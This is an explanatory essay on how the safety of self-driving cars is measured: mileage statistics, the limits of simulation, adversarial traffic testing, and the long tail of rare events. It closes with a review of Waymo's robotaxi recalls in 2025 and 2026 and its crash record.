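A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion. Less serious events are more common, so they take fewer miles to study. A fleet can show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, and the rate of reported crashes with 1.6 million crash-free miles.

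Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the same calculation would only put the death rate below about 1.5 per 100 million miles. Waymo also changed its software over that period, so the miles do not all test the same version. It also reports "billions" of simulated miles. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, even 2 billion would be more than seven times the required 275 million.

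One objection is that the calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, proposes calculating instead how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose the car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. After 50 million miles without a death, an engineer who started out 90 percent sure that the car was good should put the chance that it is bad at about 1 percent, but one who started out undecided should put it at about 10 percent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

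Simulation can supply some of that earlier confidence. This is more reasonable than adding simulated miles to real ones, but any error in the simulator carries over into the conclusion.

### Why simulated miles do not count as real ones

Simulated miles, like the warehouse robot's simulated patrols, come from a distribution that someone chose. Even if we could prove from them that a car never kills anyone in the situations that distribution contains, the missing situations could still cause more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Ruling that out would take the same 275 million real miles as before. In this worst case, where we assume nothing about how the missing situations resemble the simulated ones, the simulated miles don't reduce the number of real miles needed.

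Engineers fill simulators with difficult scenes, so a thousand simulated miles with other cars cutting in may test the software harder than a million miles of empty freeway. But converting the simulated miles into a crash rate requires knowing how often each scene occurs on real roads.

Simulated road users may also react unrealistically. Suppose a robotaxi driving at 30 miles per hour (13.4 m/s) brakes hard for a plastic bag, with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. If both cars brake equally hard, the second needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. A simulated driver who reacts in half a second covers 6.7 m, so the simulator would record a safe stop. A real driver who is looking at the radio and takes 1.5 seconds covers 20.1 m and hits the robotaxi.

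Repeated runs of one scene provide much less evidence than the same number of different scenes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports running each simulation five times, and the repeats never changed whether a crash happened. Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 scenes a thousand times each without a failure. If the 10 million runs were independent, they would limit the failure rate to about 3 in 10 million. But if each scene always ends the same way, the evidence amounts to only 10,000 runs, and the limit is about 3 in 10,000.

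### Replaying recorded drives

Simulation is more useful for answering narrower questions than for estimating the overall death rate. A self-driving car records what its sensors detect, so engineers can rerun a past drive with new software in control. Waymo reruns its recordings to look for situations where its system might fail. If a safety driver took over during a test drive, a rerun can also show what the car would have done otherwise.

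Such tests are good for comparing two versions of the software in situations that really occurred. They become less reliable the more the new version departs from the recorded drive. If the old software yielded to a van and the new software goes first, the recorded van still moves as though the car had yielded. The engineers then need a separate model of how the van's driver would have reacted.

Changing the car's route in simulation causes another problem, because the car's cameras never recorded the view from the new route. According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes produce broken images when the simulated route strays too far from the original. Its newer simulator fills in the missing views with a generative model. Engineers can use it to ask whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The images may well be convincing, but the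 answer still depends on how the other drivers would have behaved.

### Putting the software into real fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the company's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. They started with all 107 that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Chandler overlapped the company's operational design domain, the conditions in which it declares its cars fit to drive. After they excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, changed roads or speed limits above 45 miles per hour, 72 remained. Engineers at an outside firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who would use the results or what for.

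In each crash, the team replaced one driver at a time with the Waymo software. It distinguished the initiator, whose unexpected move started the sequence, from the responder, who had to react to it. When the software drives more slowly than the original human, the two vehicles might miss each other, making the simulation uninformative. The team therefore worked out where the software would have driven without the other vehicle, and adjusted the timing so that the paths still crossed. It then started the car far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, and let the software respond.

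In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by obeying red lights, yielding properly and staying in its lane. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, 20 of them without needing to brake or swerve hard, and made 4 others less severe. The remaining 3 were unchanged because a vehicle struck the car from behind. Among the 4 less severe crashes, the largest proportional reduction in the estimated risk of serious injury was from 11 to 0.7 percent, and the smallest was from 48 to 37 percent.

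These results are strong evidence that the software would not repeat common human errors, and good evidence that it reacts well to other people's errors. But with 39 cases, the true share of avoided crashes could plausibly be between 67 and 91 percent. The simulation used a single reconstruction of each crash and average sensor performance, and it mostly left out surrounding traffic that might have blocked the car's view. However, the test was harder in one respect, because the other simulated driver never braked or swerved, whereas real drivers often do.

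The study's main limitation is that it includes only crashes in which a human failed, so it contains no situations that humans handle easily and software might not. A car that killed someone once every million miles in such situations could score 100 percent on this test while being about 90 times as deadly as the average human driver. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not cover crashes the system itself might cause, and say that Waymo uses other methods to look for them. The road was also dry in every crash for which the police had recorded its condition.

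### Concentrating on the dangerous moments

Random tests are as wasteful for cars as for robots. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where braking by the lead car is dangerous only at certain distances and speeds.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create the dangerous cases. Their simulated cars usually behave as recorded human drivers do, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely than normal to cut in or brake. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, because nearly all of the training data contained nothing dangerous. The network learned to cause crashes after Feng and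 colleagues removed the harmless moments, which made up 99.3 percent of the time steps, and joined up the remaining ones.

The program weights the crashes by importance sampling, as in the warehouse aisle, to recover the true crash rate. In 400 m tests on a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32 percent of runs with the trained traffic, but only about once in 6.3 million runs with ordinary traffic. Each crash with the trained traffic therefore counts, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash with ordinary traffic. Reaching a chosen precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues claim that their method is between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster across their experiments, which included driving a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks.

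A speed-up of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the accelerated tests give the same average result as slow tests in the same simulated traffic. They argue that this traffic represents real roads because it comes entirely from recorded human driving. Recordings are a reasonable basis for estimating how often drivers brake or change lanes, but they contain few of the rarest maneuvers. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the simulated ones, the fast and slow tests would give the same wrong crash rate.

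The virtual drivers also have a limited set of moves. In the experiment on causing crashes, each could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations every tenth of a second. These moves can produce many different traffic conflicts, which the method searches very efficiently, but they can't produce other hazards, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

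A learned world model is a neural network trained to produce what sensors would show as a vehicle moves through a scene. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses. An engineer can change a scene by describing it in words, moving the road users or driving differently. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

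The company mainly argues that a model trained only on its own driving data would be limited to what its fleet has encountered, whereas Genie 3 has learned from videos of much else. The company's examples include a tornado, a raging fire, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, a truck facing the wrong way, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

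World models clearly let engineers test a wider range of conditions. Waymo also claims that its model is "ensuring the Waymo Driver can navigate long-tail challenges" before it meets them on the road, but its announcement does not support that claim. The announcement includes generated scenes but no figures for how closely they match real sensor data, how many of the billions of simulated miles involved rare events, or how often the software handled those events correctly.

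Generating a flooded street does not show that the car will respond properly to one, and flooded roads have led to a recall of Waymo's robotaxis. A still pool may look much the same whether it is 10 cm or 60 cm deep, and training a model mostly on videos does little to teach it the correct depth or loss of grip. Software that learns to stop at any standing water may be enough, but it will also stop at puddles. As with other scene generators, an engineer has to think of asking for a flood, and nobody knows how probable the resulting scene is.

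### Checking the simulator against the road

Whether a simulation is credible depends on what engineers want to conclude from it. To check directly that a simulator predicts the right death rate, they would need to measure the real rate, and then they would hardly need the simulator for that. If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

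Researchers can use real miles to check a simulator's predictions of events more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at human rates, it takes 51 million miles to measure the rate of reported crashes to within 20 percent, and 125 million to measure the rate of reported injuries. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles at those rates has therefore driven far enough to test a simulator on both. A safer fleet needs more miles because it has fewer crashes to count. If its injury rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would need 625 million miles to measure that rate equally well. Extending the result from injuries to deaths also requires assuming that fatal crashes have similar causes to those that only injure, which may not be true.

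Other checks test parts of a simulation. Scanlon and colleagues compared their simulated sensors with recorded sensor data, and a person inspected each reconstructed crash. Fremont and colleagues replayed simulated cases on a real track. This is a stronger check because it tests the car's software, brakes and tires together, but it covers few cases.

Regulators have to decide how much simulated evidence to accept before a car goes on the road. Kalra and Paddock treated simulation as a supplement to real-world testing and expected some uncertainty to remain even with both. They recommended pilot programs, regular safety reviews, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. This approach fits the evidence better than requiring a fixed number of simulated miles, which a developer could reach by running easy scenes.

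### What happens if surprises keep coming

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the events missing from a simulator may be too numerous for developers to find and fix one by one. His reason is the long tail, the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common.

Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The worlds differ in how many kinds of surprise make up that rate. In both, developers drive a billion test miles and fix every kind they encounter.

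| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | nearly all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | hardly any surprises left | 1.01 million |

In general, if surprise $i$ occurs $p_i$ times per mile, the rate of surprises that remains after $T$ miles of driving and perfect fixing is

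$$R(T)=\sum_i p_i\,e^{-p_iT}.$$

The exponential is the probability that the developers have not yet met surprise $i$. It is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, if there are 100 kinds of surprise, and $e^{-0.01}$, or about 99 percent, if there are 100,000. With 100,000 kinds, halving the risk would take about 69 billion miles.

A company that extrapolates from early progress can therefore expect far more improvement than it will get. Suppose half of the risk comes from 50 common kinds of surprise and half from 50,000 rare ones. The first billion miles remove the common kinds and double the distance between surprises, to 2.02 million miles. The second billion raises it only to 2.04 million.

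Real surprises probably range from fairly common to extremely rare. A standard model makes the rate of the $i$-th most common kind proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. After $T$ miles, the remaining risk then falls roughly as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. Halving the risk takes four times as many miles if $\beta=2$, and 32 times as many if $\beta=1.25$. Much of the disagreement about how soon testing will make cars safe is about the value of $\beta$, which is hard to estimate because it depends on the kinds of surprise nobody has seen yet.

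Simulation can speed up the search for surprises, but only for the kinds it can produce. If a simulator could generate 30 percent of the 100,000 kinds, and developers fixed all of those perfectly, the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million to 1.43 million miles. Billions more simulated miles would not increase it further. The best argument for world models is that they may raise the share of surprises a simulator can generate.

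Fixes do not always work, either. Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo cars to stop for its buses. He speculates that systems trained as a single network from sensors to steering are hard to correct once they have learned a bad habit. Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* argues that progress is also slow because most training updates come from common scenes that teach little, and because there are many valid ways to drive through a scene. Mobileye sells its own driving systems, so it has a stake in which approach looks best.

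Developers could also fix problems after near misses, before anyone gets hurt. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider this argument in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* and point out that one cause may affect many cars at once. If 1,000 robotaxis met the same unfamiliar condition during one storm, and each had a 1 percent chance of crashing, about ten would crash before engineers could change anything. Fixing problems after near misses also helps only if the same surprises recur. In the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly every one is the first of its kind, so a fix prevents very little.

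### Whether the surprises fall into fewer types

The usual reply to Koopman is that he divides surprises into too many kinds. An elephant, a longhorn, a huge tumbleweed and a sofa on the freeway are different objects, but a car can respond to all of them by slowing down and keeping clear. If the 100,000 kinds formed 100 types of 1,000 each, a car would meet each type once every 100 million miles. Koopman's second world would then become his first, provided that a fix for one member of a type worked for all the others.

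The result therefore depends mainly on how far each fix carries over to similar situations. If each fix protected against only a tenth of the remaining situations of its type, a billion miles would lower the risk by about half instead of nearly to zero. Koopman accepts part of this reply. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says that identifying classes of unusual situations from road data will help, but that a heavy tail could still defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

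His examples also show why grouping by appearance is risky. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but with the worker, it has to wait until the sign changes. Every object in both scenes is common in training data, and only the combination is new. A puddle and a flood also look alike but call for different responses. Responding cautiously to the whole type is dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard for every unfamiliar object risks being hit from behind.

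A fix for one event probably helps prevent others when the events involve obstacles, because a general rule of avoiding large objects covers many cases. It is much less likely to help in situations whose meaning depends on context, such as hand signals, detours and school buses. Companies with large fleets have the records to count how often a fix for one event also prevented others, which would help settle the question.

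Koopman thinks companies have already conceded that they cannot train for everything, because they employ people who advise the cars remotely. This is like the fallback that a runtime monitor triggers, with a human in place of a controller. It works only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman notes that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote adviser then needs time to understand the scene, potentially tens of seconds. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 110 m in ten seconds, so it must be able to stop somewhere safe by itself before the advice arrives.

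## What robotaxis met on public roads in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxi fleets can reveal conditions that their designers never thought to test, because nobody chooses what a car meets on a public road. Waymo has by far the largest fleet in the United States. By late 2025 it was driving about 2 million miles a week without human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Between May 2025 and November 2026, the company filed six safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These recalls are notices of software defects and do not mean that the cars leave the road, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* explains. In each filing, Waymo describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy.

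### Gates and school buses

The earliest of the six recalls covers 1,212 vehicles and concerns chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo lists 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo's safety reviews had identified the weakness before NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. The company finished installing better software in December 2024 and filed the recall more than four months later.

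The school-bus recall is more revealing. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles:

1. The software makes the car stop for a school bus, but it also tries not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses.
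2. A software release dated August 20 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the car sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions for this behavior between September 25 and November 14. It installed a fix in all the cars between November 5 and November 17.

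This explanation probably covers only some of the cases. Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes by early December. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first happened in May, the August release cannot have caused it. Austin's district told reporters of a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

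In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The defect would have been hard to catch in a small trial. At 2 million miles a week, the 12 citations averaged about one per 1.2 million miles. A hundred cars with average mileage would have needed about 18 weeks to receive one. Citations don't include passes that no camera or officer recorded, so a trial might have caught an example sooner, but a few weeks without a recorded violation would have proved little.

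### Water on a fast road

On April 20, 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it away.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. It did not say what caused the defect. The software may have been balancing the danger of the water against the risk of being hit from behind after stopping in a fast lane, but this is a guess.

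On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report, and in a May 11 letter NHTSA (2026) required an amended report describing that remedy. Also in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

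### Closed freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

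In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said some of its cars entered freeway construction zones because they did not recognize them, and some because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among construction signs with police in the distance, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo suspended freeway driving again, began to update the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving from June 25. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

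The problem returned in the fall, with eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, cited two events when it explained its response. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

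In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes so no one can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for a crew. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by his first traffic break and staying behind the police car.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." The agency said the November incidents followed Waymo's corrective actions for similar events in May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles on November 19. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

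### An officer out of sight and a city without power

Waymo filed another recall of the same 4,488 vehicles that day, over a crash on May 8, 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) has the most detailed account, and a Reuters report agrees with its main points. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the car stopped when one of them signaled. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

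The car had the information it needed, but the officer's last signal was no longer visible. A policy without memory would fail in the same way, though nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software failed to retain the signal or treated it as expired. Obeying the last signal until the officer gives a new one would have prevented this crash, but could leave a car waiting after the officer has left. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

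IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. None of the six recalls concerns this event. One stopped car is a small nuisance, but an outage affects many cars at once, which is the danger that Koopman, Kane and Black described.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the conditions

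The company or a regulator had named nearly all of these conditions before they caused trouble. That is a fairer test than hindsight, which makes almost any condition look foreseeable.

Waymo's reviews had flagged gates and chains, and its software had a rule for stopping at school buses. The generated scenes that the company published two months before the San Antonio flood included a flooded street. When freeway service began, Waymo engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and law-enforcement activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2024 also covered how the software detects and responds to traffic control devices, such as signs and cones. The car in the May 2026 crash obeyed the officer at first, so its designers had planned for hand signals.

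Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-CEO, called the school-bus incident in Atlanta an "edge case," meaning a rare situation at the limit of what designers planned for. The term does not fit well, because school buses stop with their lights flashing every school day. It is much more likely that nobody anticipated the combination of a bus, a new prediction method and a rule about priority vehicles.

Combinations of conditions are hard to foresee because there are so many. A list of 100 road conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing each condition separately would not find a bus rule that fails only alongside another rule, or a hand signal that the car follows only while the hand is in view. Automated searches can find such combinations, as the adversaries did with ANYmal, but only if the simulator includes every part of the combination.

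*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo prepared for freeways in simulation, making many versions of each scenario by changing its own car's behavior, the actions of others and the environment. Waymo did not say in its recall filings whether those versions included closed lanes, so the failures could have come from scenes missing from the simulations or from scenes that the software had practiced and still handled badly.

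For the same reason, only Waymo could sort the cases with confidence by the four ways in which reality can escape training. Some tentative matches are possible:

- The flooded road may have been a value outside its range, since the defect appeared only on faster roads.
- The power outage would count as a frozen parameter if traffic lights in the simulator nearly always worked.
- The school-bus defect resembles a structural mismatch, because the error was in how the software modeled other road users' intentions. An older recall is a clearer example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Waymo described software from before December 20, 2023 that wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle in a particular configuration.
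- The traffic break and the hidden officer are the likeliest to have appeared in no training scenario.

The closed lanes fit none of these neatly, because Waymo blamed recognition in some cases and priorities in others.

The four ways describe gaps in training, but several of the robotaxi failures happened after the car had recognized the danger. The cars slowed for the water, stopped or slowed for the buses, and stopped for the officer, but then drove on. A runtime monitor that only detected unfamiliar conditions would have added little in those cases. The cars needed a rule that kept them stopped until the danger had passed, and a safe place to wait.

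### The crash record

Waymo estimates that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than people driving in the same cities, 83 percent fewer that set off airbags and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the pedestrian figure in another form, as Waymo's claim to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles. That mileage is enough to compare injuries, but by Kalra and Paddock's calculation it is too little to determine the death rate.

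Understanding AI, a newsletter, checked the claim against the crash reports that Waymo submitted to NHTSA between August 15, 2025 and March 16, 2026. In that period, driverless Waymos had 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, over probably more than 100 million miles. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. The newsletter concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes, and that when its cars made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious.

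This is good evidence, though it relies on reports Waymo wrote. A separate Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that total accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road.

The crash reports show robotaxis stopping too readily, while the recalls describe them driving on when they should have stopped. Both can be accurate, because crash counts leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed lanes, so hundreds of such passes could leave its crash statistics unchanged, even if a car passing a stopped bus avoided hitting a child only because none was crossing.

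The comparison with human drivers has a further weakness. Waymo decides when and where its cars drive, and since April 2026 it has kept them off some roads in heavy rain, while people still drive there and sometimes crash. Unless the human benchmark also leaves out those miles, the comparison favors Waymo a little more each time the company stops driving in a dangerous condition.

Some serious events are still under investigation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

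### What the reports leave out

A company can find a weakness in its fleet records only after the public has been exposed to it. In the school bus case, Waymo collected the evidence while children were crossing the road.

The records are also incomplete. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is empty or marked "not reported" in the filings on gates, school buses, floods and June's construction zones. Waymo explained the school-bus defect elsewhere on the form, but not why the car drove into the flood. No filing gives the number of times the cars handled the same condition correctly, so an outsider can't calculate a failure rate. The 13 entries into construction zones in April and May would be alarming out of 100 encounters, but much less so out of 100,000.

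Near misses are mostly absent from the public record unless someone outside the company notices them. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about one car, and judged from the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. A video of the traffic break had spread widely before the California ban became public. Waymo's own field monitoring found the first known school-bus event, so the company evidently has better records than it publishes.

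Recalls probably also favor conditions that recur. Four of the six describe repeated events, in which engineers could find a pattern. The flood and hand-signal recalls each followed a single event, but a strange event that happens once and harms nobody may never appear in a public document. If Koopman is right that most surprises are of rare kinds, public records undercount them, and the fact that nearly all the recalled conditions were foreseeable is weaker evidence than it seems.

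### Keeping the cars out

In three of the six recalls, Waymo's first remedy was to narrow its operational design domain by keeping the cars off certain roads.

| Recall | Vehicles | First remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Software update | Waymo filed the recall after the update |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update | Further incidents, and a federal review of the update |
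| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | No driving where flooding is likely on fast roads | Paused service in Georgia and Texas |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving | Software update, then 11 more closed-lane events |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips | Remedy still in development in late November |
| Officers' hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update | Update completed before the filing |

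Restricting where cars drive is fast. Waymo restricted driving near flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, and freeway driving the day after the Bay Area cars drove between the cones. The school-bus correction, by contrast, reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event. A restriction also protects against causes nobody has found yet, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane for any reason.

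But narrowing works only for conditions that a company can locate in advance. Freeways are on the map, and weather forecasts give some warning of floods. A school bus or a police officer can appear on almost any street, which may be why Waymo relied on software for them. A company can sometimes restrict driving by time as well. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., about a third of the day, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models* (2025), but the only remedy in Waymo's filing was software.

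A robotaxi also has to stay on the roads it is approved for. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car had no suitable fallback there and stopped in the right lane, about 30 meters past the ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it in the next two minutes. A fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

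Waymo cannot tell whether its cars have gotten better at handling closed freeway lanes if they never encounter any. The DMV will not lift its ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its software can still encounter cones and patrol cars while a person is ready to brake.
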